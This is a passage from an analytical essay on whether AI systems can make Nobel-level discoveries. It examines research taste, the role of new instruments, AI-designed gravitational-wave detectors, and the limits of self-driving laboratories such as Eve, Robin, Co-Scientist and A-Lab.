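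Matching the community is a doubtful measure of taste, since an original idea might match nothing. The oldest of the six models, Llama 4 Scout, matched the most human ideas and got the worst reviews. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) reported a similarly odd result in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, where small Qwen2.5 models beat GPT-4.1. Zhong and colleagues checked whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, and reviewers expected them to succeed even less often than the matched ones. But the reviewers were again judging proposals before any experiment. Most of the models were also small and cheap, so stronger ones might do better.

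### Choosing the problem

King writes that people are still better than machines at identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable". This is hard to test directly because a question's importance may take decades to emerge. Researchers have mostly measured variety instead, on the reasonable assumption that a system that keeps proposing the same few questions will miss most of the important ones.

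Zhong and colleagues compared research proposals from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with human papers in the field of automated research. The human papers covered 200 kinds of task. An equally large set of proposals from agents free to pick any topic covered only 36. Agents with assigned topics covered 125, and those that could also see one another's earlier proposals covered 192. Zhong and colleagues conclude that AI's main weakness is in finding approaches, not directions. But the agents covered most of the field only after software assigned their topics, so their own choice of problems looks weak too.

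Bisht and colleagues got related results from an experiment they call the hypothesis hivemind. They tested 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI on 50 papers about AI for materials and 52 from the journal PLOS Biology. In one task, the models had to work out the hypothesis behind a paper's experiments, so their answers should agree. In the other, they read the full paper and proposed new hypotheses to extend it, so their answers should vary. Each model did each task ten times per paper.

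Software then turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored the similarity between lists, with 1 as the maximum. For the new hypotheses in materials science, answers from the same model averaged 0.72, and answers from different providers averaged 0.64. In biology the figures were 0.76 and 0.69. Bisht and colleagues also estimated the effective number of distinct hypotheses, which is 1 if ten answers are identical and 10 if they have nothing in common. Asking ten models once each, instead of one model ten times, raised this number from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology.

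The absolute numbers are hard to interpret. Ten extensions of the same paper share a lot of vocabulary, so they would score well below 10 even if their science were quite different. Bisht and colleagues also compared the models only with one another, not with people, and each paper supplied the problem. Still, the experiment shows fairly convincingly that consulting several companies' models adds little variety.

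*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compares ideas from nine models with those in 11,683 published papers. The models received the earlier work behind each paper and proposed a new idea. Between 47 and 64 percent of the models' ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12 percent of the ideas in the papers. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they told the models to look for gaps across the papers. Connecting separate fields can also be valuable. King gives the example of Don Swanson, who in 1986 linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, by combining two literatures, neither of which had mentioned the link. But the human papers more often began with something like an unexplained result or a method that failed.

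AI may also affect which problems people choose. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But the range of topics shrank by 4.63 percent, and engagement between scientists fell by 22 percent, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. AI-assisted work tended to move towards areas that already had plenty of data.

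These are correlations, and productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. The papers date from 1980 to 2025, according to Physics World, so most predate today's agents, and people chose all the topics. But a tool that supplies missing data can apparently widen a field, as AlphaFold seems to have done. Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins that already had one.

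### Does training pull models towards the consensus?

Bisht and colleagues think the narrowness comes from how developers build the models. A language model first learns from published text, which mostly records what worked and what a field accepts. Failed experiments rarely appear in it, although they can be very informative. In one study Bisht and colleagues cite, a model trained on a laboratory's unpublished failures predicted the conditions for making new crystals better than experienced chemists did. Developers then adjust the model towards answers that human raters prefer, which tend to be familiar ones. As AI-written papers enter the training data of later models, this narrowness could increase.

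Choosing the right questions could matter a great deal for Nobel-level work. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which crystallographers considered impossible. They were hostile for years, but Shechtman was right, and he won the 2011 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering what are now called quasicrystals. Bisht and colleagues suspect a statistical model would have dismissed the pattern as an error.

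Most human experts dismissed it too, so the example shows the value of having one person who disagrees, not that people are less conformist than machines. Copies of similar models may not include one that disagrees. The hivemind result is consistent with this explanation, but Bisht and colleagues didn't test it by comparing models before and after training on human preferences.

Mathematical results from 2026 are good evidence that AI models can overcome the pull toward consensus. OpenAI's models disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, although most experts believed both. The models were presumably trained on plenty of text that took the consensus for granted. But a proof doesn't depend on anyone's expectations, so once a system can check its answers, an unpopular answer has as good a chance as any other.

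Sampling more widely might help in other fields, but asking for more ideas does little. When Zhong and colleagues made their groups of agents up to 17 times larger, the match with human ideas levelled off far below the human level. Assigning different topics increases variety much more, but it requires a good list of topics.

Developers could also reward models for results instead of approval, as Mule and colleagues did with benchmark scores. Bisht and colleagues recommend using scientific simulators in the same way. This should help models judge ideas and pick experiments, at least where the simulator is accurate. It is less clear how to reward a model for choosing an important problem. Citations, the obvious candidate, measure what other scientists liked, and a model trained on them might well have advised Shechtman to work on something else. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional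 traces across the social sciences* (2026) replaces citations with the journal that accepted each study, which avoids waiting for citations to accumulate but still rewards approval.

The simplest remedy is for people to supply the goal. This takes very little time per project and would satisfy Clark's forecast, but not Rodriques's. It also relies on people continuing to choose good goals. James Evans, a co-author of Hao's study, warns in the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* that local incentives push scientists to optimise what they already know. Bisht and colleagues similarly complain that researchers now start from what an AI tool can do, then look for a problem that fits it.

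### Does taste matter less when testing is cheap?

For judging ideas, it does. The average cost of finding an idea that works is

cost per success = (cost of one test) / (share of ideas that work)

Suppose better taste raises the share of ideas that work from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. If a test costs $1,000, the cost of a success falls from $100,000 to $10,000, a saving that a large company would welcome but doesn't need. If a test costs $1 million, the same improvement saves $90 million per success. OpenAI's attempts in mathematics were cheap enough for most of them to fail. A company testing treatments for Parkinson's disease in patients can't afford so many failures, so taste matters most in the fields where Rodriques expects the first great discovery, but almost all the measurements of AI's taste come from computer science.

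Cheap tests help much less with choosing the problem, even if a laboratory could afford something close to Kitano's exhaustive search. In the battery example, a robot might measure how well thousands of solid materials conduct ions and correctly identify the best conductor. Bisht and colleagues point out that a battery material also has to be stable against the electrodes and possible to manufacture in bulk. If manufacturing is the main obstacle, the robot has answered the wrong question, and more conductivity tests won't reveal the mistake.

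## How much Nobel-winning science came from new instruments?

Answering even a well-chosen question may require an instrument that doesn't exist yet. Einstein predicted gravitational waves, tiny ripples in spacetime, in 1916. Physicists first detected them in 2015 with LIGO, a pair of detectors with arms four kilometres long. If most Nobel-level discoveries depend on new instruments in this way, an AI with only today's equipment will miss most of them, however well it reasons.

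Two researchers have calculated what share of science Nobels went to methods and instruments. One got 28 percent and the other 82 percent, mainly because they counted different things.

### Two counts

Alexander Krauss, of the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, has the larger dataset. It covers 761 major discoveries, of which 533 won a Nobel (including the economics prize) between 1901 and 2022. The other 228 come from seven books that list the 100 greatest scientists and their discoveries. *Discovery tools* (2026) reports that 149 of the 533 Nobel discoveries, or 28 percent, were themselves methods or tools. Krauss defines a method as a systematic technique, such as a controlled trial, and a tool as a systematic instrument, such as a telescope. Both must extend what people can observe, measure or analyse, and work for more than one question. The other 384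 Nobel discoveries were experimental or theoretical.

The psychologist Anthony Greenwald's *There Is Nothing So Theoretical as a Good Method* (2012) used only two categories, method and theory, for the 1991 to 2011 prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine. The last row below combines his figures for theory and for existing methods.

| | Physics | Chemistry | Medicine | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
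| Theory | 8 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Method | 20 | 22 | 21 | 63 |
| Method awards that relied on existing methods | 3 | 4 | 11.3 | 18.3 |
| Share of all awards that needed no new method | 39% | 31% | 58% | 42% |

Greenwald counted each separate achievement once, however many scientists shared the prize for it, so 63 annual prizes became 77 contributions. Two medicine awards count as half method and half theory. The odd fraction in the table comes from the 2000 medicine prize, where Greenwald judged that one of the three laureates had relied on existing methods. Weighting every annual prize equally would lower theory's share only from 18 to 17 percent. But Greenwald's counting rule classifies some theory as method, such as Robert Laughlin's part of the 1998 physics prize, which he won for explaining what the other two laureates had measured.

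Greenwald's 82 percent is so high because his "method" category covers nearly everything that isn't theory. The 2008 award for the discovery of HIV counts as a method award even though Greenwald found no newly created method in the Nobel press release. Krauss would presumably call it an experimental discovery. Excluding awards that relied on existing methods lowers Greenwald's share to 58 percent. He also did all the coding alone, so nobody knows how often a second coder would have agreed with him.

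### What the counts can support

Three claims are easily confused: that the prize honoured an instrument, that the discovery needed a new instrument, and that nobody would have made the discovery without it. Each claim is stronger than the one before and has less evidence to support it.

Georges Charpak won the 1992 physics prize for inventing particle detectors, in particular the multiwire proportional chamber. Krauss's 28 percent measures how often prizes honour instruments.

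The 2007 physics prize was awarded for a discovery that new equipment made possible, not for the equipment itself. Albert Fert and Peter Grünberg had independently found that a magnetic field can greatly change the electrical resistance of a stack of very thin layers. They could do this only because others had developed ways to make such layers in the 1970s. Greenwald's 58 percent is the closest we have to a count of such cases, but it also includes prizes for the methods themselves.

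Krauss (2024) goes much further in *Redefining the scientific method* and claims that all 761 Nobel discoveries required sophisticated methods or instruments. But mathematics and statistics count as sophisticated methods, and a method doesn't have to be new. Scientists used statistical methods in 62 percent of the discoveries. The result confirms that modern science is technical, but it is little help in estimating how often a discovery has to wait for a new instrument.

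The detection of gravitational waves, which won the 2017 physics prize, would not have happened without a new instrument. LIGO had to measure a change in the distance between its mirrors of about a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. Physicists could calculate the size of the signal in advance, so they knew that no existing detector could pick it up. However, Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor had already found indirect evidence with an ordinary radio telescope: a pair of stars whose orbit shrinks as it should if they are giving off gravitational waves. Their discovery won the 1993 prize.

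For most discoveries, nobody can do that kind of calculation. Krauss's *Predictable serendipity* (2026) comes closest to an argument. It finds that discoveries usually put down to luck tend to follow soon after a new tool, and that other researchers with the same tool could have made them. This is decent evidence that the discoverers were replaceable, but weaker evidence about whether the tools were, since a different tool might have led to the same discovery. So there is no good estimate of how many Nobel discoveries had an indispensable instrument.

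### Did the tools really come first?

Hindsight is one reason to distrust these figures, because it is easy to find the tool behind a famous discovery and call it decisive. Krauss reduces this problem by coding each discovery from the paper that announced it, not from later histories. But one of his rules counts a method as new if someone had "recently" developed it and was applying it to the problem for the first time, which leaves room for judgement. The sample also contains only successes, and measuring how much a new instrument raises the chance of a discovery would require including instruments that led nowhere. Krauss accepts that failed methods tend to disappear from the record, but replies that failed experiments and theories do too.

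Another problem is that instruments themselves depend on theory. Greenwald acknowledges that physicists used existing theory to design several of the prize-winning particle detectors and to interpret their output. He told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Methodological Innovation*, that the synergy between method and theory was his main point. Krauss concedes less to theory. He argues that the inventors of the ten tools that contributed most often to later Nobel discoveries were mostly trying to fix a practical shortcoming of an earlier tool. Arne Tiselius, for example, developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules using an electric field, because the ultracentrifuge couldn't separate proteins well enough. Krauss is probably right about motives, but an inventor with a practical motive can still depend on theory. Charles Townes's maser, the forerunner of the laser, is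 one of the ten tools, and it works by a process that Einstein had described in 1917.

Sometimes the idea did come first, as with Roger Penrose's theorem about black holes. Krauss answers that Penrose used mathematics, which he counts as a sophisticated method. But if mathematics counts, it is hard to imagine any counterexample. The same study has a more useful figure: only about 5 percent of Nobel discoveries used neither observation nor experiment.

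The physicist Freeman Dyson reached a similar view without a dataset. In a passage quoted in Rickard's *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions*, he counts about twenty revolutions driven by tools in the last 500 years and seven driven by concepts. Krauss also argues, in *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts*, that science is not a series of conceptual revolutions, because scientists have abandoned only 1 percent of major discoveries. This shows that discoveries usually survive a change of theory, but not whether tools or ideas led to them.

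### A detector designed by AI

If new instruments matter this much, then AI's ability to design them matters too. The most detailed example of AI instrument design comes from gravitational-wave physics. In LIGO, a laser beam splits in two, travels along two perpendicular arms, bounces off mirrors and recombines. A passing gravitational wave lengthens one arm while it shortens the other, which changes how the two beams combine.

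Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) calculate in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* that ten optical elements, such as lasers and mirrors, allow more than 100 million layouts, each with its own settings to tune. That is too many to try one by one, and a program can't move gradually from one layout to another, because a mirror is either there or not.

They solved this by starting with a grid that has a mirror or beam splitter in every possible place. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so the program can turn one layout into another by slowly changing how transparent each part is. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers. The simulator Finesse calculates how sensitive each design would be at 100 frequencies, and designs that put too much laser power on a component lose points.

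The search program, Urania, keeps a pool of thousands of designs. It picks designs at random, favouring the better ones, and alters them slightly. It then improves each one in small steps until no small change helps. If the result is better than the original, it replaces the original in the pool. Meanwhile, another routine removes parts that make no difference. The whole search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or around 170 years on a single processor.

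Urania found more than 50 designs that beat LIGO Voyager, an upgrade designed by people. Krenn and colleagues had first tuned Voyager's own settings for each target, so the improvement had to come from the layout. For the aftermath of collisions between neutron stars, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector that is 4.1 times as sensitive can see 4.1 times as far in every direction, so the number of events within reach grows by

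4.1³ ≈ 69

The average gain for supernovae was lower, at 1.6, or about four times as many events. The researchers then analyzed several designs to see why they worked. Most of these feed each arm with its own laser instead of splitting a single beam. One uses two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager needs one 152-watt laser.

All of these gains are simulated, and they are measured against Voyager, which *A Cryogenic Silicon Interferometer for Gravitational-wave Detection* (2020) presents as a concept for a future upgrade. The main comparison also leaves out thermal noise (jitter caused by heat), which Krenn and colleagues analyse separately. Still, many of the designs would fit LIGO's existing sites without drastic changes.

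Urania did much less than someone who invents a new kind of instrument. People had already decided that gravitational waves were worth detecting, that the detectors should use lasers and mirrors, which frequencies mattered and which parts were allowed. A newer project with a wider scope, described in *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues, 2026), uses machine learning to choose the length and orientation of several detectors together, then their internal settings. It is at an earlier stage, and the team has so far demonstrated it only on fictional detectors at two token locations.

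### What this means for the forecasts

Suppose first that AI can only make better use of existing instruments. By Greenwald's coding, 42 percent of the contributions from 1991 to 2011 needed no new method, or about three every two years. That is a rough guide at best, because some of these contributions were theories that had to wait for new machines to confirm them. Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa waited almost three decades for confirmation of theirs. But Clark's and Rodriques's forecasts each require only one discovery, so a lack of new instruments can't rule out either. It is a bigger problem for Kitano, who wants a continuous flow of discoveries. The split by field slightly favors Rodriques's hopes for medicine, where 58 percent of the awards needed no new method. It is less encouraging for materials, since the figure for chemistry was only 31 percent.

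If AI can design new instruments as well, the other 58 percent become possible, but people would still have to build the instruments, and the time that takes varies enormously. Krauss estimates that most of his ten tools cost less than $1,000 to develop in today's money. Ernest Lawrence's first working particle accelerator cost about $25 in 1929, or $467 now. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies tiny samples of DNA millions of times, needed little more than a test tube, some simple reagents and a source of heat. If an AI thought of something comparable in 2028, an ordinary laboratory could try it soon afterwards. A new gravitational-wave detector, however, would not be ready until long after Rodriques's 2030 deadline. The cheap examples are also all at least forty years old, and people may already have found most of the great instruments that can be developed so cheaply.

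Some methods require no new physical instrument. John Pople, for example, won half of the 1998 chemistry prize for computational methods. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, used a trained classifier on more than three million papers and found that the share whose main contribution was a method rose from about 20 percent in 1980 to 40 percent in 2019. They attribute much of the rise to cheap computing. Their data end before language models became widespread, and they leave open whether AI will now invent methods or just add to the volume of papers. AI already writes software very well, so a computational method seems the most likely kind of Nobel-level tool for it to make by itself.

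An AI would still have to notice that a tool was missing. The inventors of Krauss's ten tools generally ran into the limits of their equipment while studying something else. An AI that never runs experiments will have fewer chances to discover such limits itself, although it could read about other people's frustrations. It might also be unusually good at borrowing techniques from distant fields, which Krauss describes as one of the common routes to a new method.

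AI could also be the new instrument itself, as AlphaFold arguably was, and Krauss mostly describes it this way. The precedents are encouraging, since each of the ten tools contributed to at least four later Nobel discoveries, and PCR contributed to ten major ones. If a general-purpose AI contributed to as many, Clark's kind of forecast would look conservative in the long run, though not necessarily by April 2027. That would not support Rodriques's forecast, which requires an AI working alone.

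## Can AI run its own experiments?

Urania could design gravitational-wave detectors without operating any physical equipment. Rodriques expects an AI to make a discovery in chemistry or medicine on its own by 2030, which would also require it to run equipment, cope when it fails and learn from the measurements. Under Clark's forecast, people could do all of this work. Self-driving laboratories already do part of it, within limits that people set.

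### The loop, step by step

Take a laboratory that looks for the best temperature for a chemical reaction. Before it starts, people decide what to optimise and which temperatures to allow, install the equipment and connect it to the software. The software keeps a statistical model of how the yield depends on temperature. For every temperature x, the model gives a predicted yield μ and an uncertainty σ. One common rule is to run the experiment with the highest

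score(x) = μ(x) + κ · σ(x)

where κ sets how much the laboratory values exploring. Suppose the model predicts a yield of 70 percent at 60 °C, give or take 2, and 65 percent at 80 °C, give or take 10. With κ = 1 the scores are 72 and 75. The laboratory tries 80 °C, although it expects a lower yield there, because the true yield could turn out much higher.

The software then translates this choice into commands for particular machines that specify, for example, how much liquid to dispense and how long to heat it. Robots carry out the commands, an instrument measures the product, and the software converts the raw signal into a yield. The model receives the new yield, and the loop starts again.

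People still refill the chemicals, replace worn parts and deal with faults. If a nozzle clogs during a run at 80 °C and no reagent reaches the flask, the instrument correctly measures a yield of zero, and the model then underestimates the yield at that temperature. A technician would check the flask, and developers can program checks for the faults they expect. But according to King, higher autonomy still requires, among other abilities, telling a failed theory from a failed experiment.

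### Eve, old and new

King's group built the original Eve to find drugs. People configured the tests and chose the targets, and Eve screened compounds, learned which ones looked promising and selected more to test. *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* reports that Eve identified new drug candidates against *Plasmodium vivax*, a malaria parasite.

In September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced results from a new version of Eve. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes this version as adding language models and automated reasoning. It studies baker's yeast, as Adam did, but looks at how nutrients change the cells' resistance to stress.

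*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates hypotheses about yeast and tests them with robots. The software searched about 60,000 known facts about yeast for logical patterns. It then used existing measurements of thousands of yeast strains, each missing one gene, to link those patterns to the amounts of amino acids in the cells. For example, strains with poor resistance to lithium tended to contain little arginine, so adding arginine might protect yeast from lithium. The software produced 1,933 hypotheses like this one and ranked them by the strength of the link. Language models designed the tests and wrote them in a form the robots could follow. The robots grew the yeast, and a mass spectrometer then measured what was in the cells.

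The team assessed nine hypotheses, one of them entirely from stored data. Resistance changed in the predicted direction in three of the nine cases. Arginine made caffeine more toxic to yeast, as predicted, but did little against lithium. Lysine protected cells from a very sugary solution, although the software had predicted the opposite.

In the one follow-up cycle, the software used the data on yeast stressed by formic acid to rank substances in the cells by how well they predicted growth. It then proposed adding aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock. This partly protected the yeast, but the result is not clear-cut, because each chemical is highly toxic to yeast on its own, and cells that are already barely growing can't show much further harm.

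People prepared stock solutions, occasionally moved plates, carried files between machines that weren't on the same network, and reviewed the experiments for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues say the system needed no intellectual input apart from its scope and limits. That seems fair for the experiments, but people still had to work out what the results meant for biology.

### Robin and Co-Scientist

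Robin comes from FutureHouse, Rodriques's laboratory, so it is a good indication of how far his forecast is from coming true. It combines language-model agents that read papers with one that analyses data. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the system on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, giving it only the name of the disease. After reviewing 151 papers, it proposed helping the cells behind the retina to swallow and clear debris. It then read about 400 more and suggested 30 existing drugs, which a language model ranked by comparing them in pairs.

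The researchers tested the top five. They gave the cells fluorescent beads to swallow, which were easier to get than the material Robin had proposed. One compound, Y-27632, worked. Robin then proposed measuring which genes it switched on, and suggested more drugs. The researchers tested ten of these, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

People ran every experiment for Robin and told its analysis agent what kind of analysis to do. Robin's outlines of experiments weren't precise enough to follow as protocols. Robin also used its tools in almost the same order every time, so Ghareeb and colleagues replaced its coordinating agent with a fixed script. The script is more reliable, but it can't change its approach partway through if the problem requires it.

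The analysis was shaky too. Robin calculated that ripasudil increased the swallowing 7.5-fold, while a person who analysed the same experiment got 1.75-fold. *Put the Lab in the Loop* gives a later figure of 1.89-fold for Robin, much closer to the human's. Robin and the human both found an improvement, but a system that picks its next experiment by effect size could be badly misled by the 7.5-fold figure.

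The claims also became more modest. In the preprint, Ghareeb and colleagues said that Robin automated the key intellectual steps of the scientific process. In the abstract of the 2026 Nature paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), they claim full automation only of generating hypotheses and analysing data. The Nature version does add a drug candidate. In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025, updated 2026), Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues report that Robin also proposed KL001, an experimental drug that would act through the cells' daily rhythm. They believe nobody had suggested this mechanism before.

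Google's Co-Scientist, described in Nature on the same day, concentrates on hypotheses. Several agents built on the Gemini model propose ideas, criticise them, rank them in a tournament and rewrite the best ones. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the system on three problems.

For acute myeloid leukaemia, cancer specialists picked five drugs from the AI's top 30 suggestions, and three of them reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The researchers then asked it for drugs that nobody had tried against this leukaemia, and tested three. One of these, KIRA6, halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, while a non-cancerous line required 180 nanomolar. But two other leukaemia lines required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose that worked on them would inhibit the non-cancerous cells more.

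*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that two of the three types of drug Co-Scientist recommended for liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver, worked in small lab-grown liver tissues. The last problem was how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Co-Scientist's top-ranked explanation after two days was the one a research group had already found by experiment but not yet published. The reasoning is impressive, but the group had already identified the puzzle and knew that it had an answer.

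Human experts set the goals, chose which of the AI's suggestions to test, and did the laboratory work. Gottweis and colleagues leave learning from experimental feedback to future versions of the system.

### A-Lab and its disputed materials

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, automated the physical work much more fully. Its robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and measured how the products scattered X-rays. Software identified the products from the X-ray patterns and proposed another recipe when one failed. In November 2023 the team reported in Nature that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described the compounds as new.

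Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and colleagues reviewed A-Lab's results and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different metals share the same positions in the crystal at random. The predicted structures gave each metal its own position, but the two arrangements can produce very similar X-ray patterns, and the software had matched the patterns to the predicted version. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

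A-Lab showed that robots can run this kind of chemistry for weeks. Its weak step was interpreting the results, which better equipment would not have fixed. Many of the newer self-driving laboratories in King's survey avoid this problem by optimising something they can measure directly. SAMPLE, for example, designs, builds and tests proteins in repeated cycles, and it can measure whether a protein performs better without having to decide whether the protein is new.

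### Where they fall on King's scale

King doesn't assign levels to these systems, so the last column is a judgement based on his definitions.

| System | Question | Cycles | Result | What people did | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve, original | Which compounds might become drugs? | Repeated | Candidates against malaria | Configured the tests, chose the targets | 3 |
| Eve, 2026 | Which nutrients change yeast's resistance to stress? | One round and one follow-up | Three of nine predictions held | Prepared solutions, moved some plates and files, reviewed safety | 3, narrowly |
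| Robin | Which drugs might treat a form of blindness? | Two rounds of drugs and a gene study | Ripasudil and KL001, in cells | Ran all experiments, decided how many drugs to test, guided the analysis | 2 |
| Co-Scientist | Three problems in medicine and microbiology | Results did not automatically return to the system | Drug candidates; an explanation that matched unpublished work | Set goals, selected candidates, ran all experiments | 2 |
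| A-Lab | Can robots make predicted compounds? | Repeated for 17 days | 41 claimed successes; novelty disputed | Set the targets and limits, supplied materials | 3 |

The systems at level 3 ran their own experiments but answered narrow questions, while Robin and Co-Scientist took on broader questions and left the experiments to people. None of the results is close to Nobel level. Clinical Laboratory International quotes Olivier Elemento, who wrote a commentary on the two Nature papers, as saying that the confirmed hypotheses largely recombine published facts. For example, Robin's literature search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 helps these eye cells swallow debris. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the FutureHouse team concedes that the discovery isn't yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to AlphaGo's famously original move.

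Both teams also stress that a scientist would always be involved, according to Nature Asia. That is a sensible way to use these systems, but it seems inconsistent with Rodriques's forecast of an AI working alone by 2030.

### What laboratories don't write down

A lot of laboratory knowledge never reaches the papers that language models learn from. Bisht and colleagues give examples from research on solid battery materials. Some published recipes reliably produce unwanted by-products that the papers don't mention. Some conductivity measurements reflect the shape of the sample instead of the material. An experienced chemist may notice that a curve looks wrong without being able to say why, so asking chemists to write more down isn't enough.

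To automate an experiment, people have to spell out some of what they know, which takes a lot of work. *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework* points out that experts traditionally have to translate their knowledge of their equipment into code, and that this gets harder as the equipment becomes more complicated. They also have to redo it for a different laboratory. This helps explain why robots that are excellent at one kind of experiment have not simply been adapted to others.

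Failures are missing for a different reason, because scientists could easily describe them but rarely publish them. An AI that reads only about successes may propose something that several groups have already tried and dropped. Gottweis and colleagues list the lack of negative results and paywalled papers among Co-Scientist's limitations.

### When results surprise

An unexpected result can mean that the hypothesis is wrong or that the experiment didn't do what it should have. Suppose a laboratory gives even odds to the idea that a nutrient protects yeast from a poison. It adds the nutrient and sees no protection. If the idea is right and the nutrient got into the cells, the test would miss the protection only 10 percent of the time. If the idea is wrong, the test would show no protection 90 percent of the time. So if a measurement confirms that the nutrient got in, the probability that the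 idea is right falls to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.1

If the nutrient never entered the cells, the test provides no evidence about the idea, and the probability stays at 0.5. The Chalmers system measured the cells' contents partly for this reason, and found that treatments meant to raise glutamate levels sometimes didn't.

Agents based on language models have been poor at revising their hypotheses when test results contradict them. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in eight fields. One task was to identify the metals dissolved in a simulated sample, which was in limited supply, by adding chemicals and watching for changes. A good chemist who suspected silver would add chloride and rule silver out if no white solid formed. An agent might run the same test, get the same result, and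 still report silver.

To find out how often this happens, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models they were testing, label the steps in a sample of the agents' written reasoning as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, then trace the connections between them. Its labels agreed closely with those of human experts on a smaller sample. By this measure, agents ignored evidence 68 percent of the time and revised a belief after a contrary result only 26 percent of the time. They never updated a belief in 71 percent of the records, and they used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in just 7 percent. The same figures for human chemists, who also ignore awkward results, would be useful for comparison.

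Better software around the AI model might not fix this. Ríos-García and colleagues built a statistical model of which agents succeeded. Of the variation it could explain, the software accounted for only 1.5 percent, compared with 41.4 percent for the base model's reasoning ability and 30.1 percent for the task and its scope.

The study compared only two fairly simple ways of connecting a model to its tools, so the 1.5 percent is weak evidence about a system like the one at Chalmers, which keeps its hypotheses and results in a database outside the language model. Another experiment in the study is harder to dismiss. The researchers gave agents the opening steps of a successful attempt, including the results. In tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, this didn't help until the agents received nearly the whole solution.

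Bisht and colleagues cite Ding and Li (2025), who tested language models in simulated discovery settings. The models could extend known results in small steps but consistently failed to notice anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. That is a serious weakness for Nobel-level work, since some of the most important discoveries, including Shechtman's quasicrystals, began with a result that didn't fit accepted theory.

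Ríos-García and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are now old. Newer models are probably better, as the Livermore heating test suggests. But among the three tested, the stronger models knew more and carried out procedures more accurately without handling evidence noticeably differently. The Livermore test is a single good result on heat conduction, so it doesn't settle whether newer models generally handle evidence better.

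### What could help

Simulations could train models to revise their beliefs. The simulated chemistry in Ríos-García and colleagues' study calculates each observation from thermodynamic data, so an agent can practise on it thousands of times without using up chemicals. Developers could reward the agent for dropping a refuted hypothesis as well as for reaching the right answer. This seems the most direct way to improve belief revision, but it would teach the agent little unwritten knowledge, because problems such as contaminated reagents occur in a simulation only if somebody programs them in.

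Automated laboratories can also record their own failures. The Chalmers system stores every outcome, including refuted hypotheses, and has already avoided one unnecessary experiment as a result. It had predicted that proline would make yeast more sensitive to formic acid, but an earlier experiment had used that combination as a control and found no such effect. Lila Sciences says in *Building the agent driven era of science with NVIDIA BioNeMo Agent Toolkit* that it trains reasoning models on data from its own autonomous laboratories, which presumably include many failures. If companies keep such data to themselves, though, other people's models will keep learning mostly from successes.

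An AI can also run experiments in someone else's laboratory. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* describes a 2021 project in which a company's software remotely controlled robots in a government laboratory to improve a test of enzyme activity. The software had to try only 7 percent of the possible combinations. Commercial cloud laboratories already carry out instructions that customers send over the internet, and an AI agent could send such instructions too. The staff would supply the practical knowledge that the agent lacks, at least for experiments they already know how to do. By King's definitions, this could still be level 3, provided the staff didn't make the scientific decisions.

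Better robots could remove most of the remaining handwork. Brunnsåker and colleagues think that custom robotics or a better laboratory layout could eliminate the plate transfers, and that additional agents could take over some of the safety review. Robots can do more delicate work than pipetting yeast. The robotic system that found good conditions for growing retinal cells, one of Kitano's examples, kept human cells alive and uncontaminated through long experiments. Robin's drugs acted on the same type of cell. Connecting that system to Robin would take a lot of engineering, but no physical step in Robin's experiments seems too hard for today's robots.

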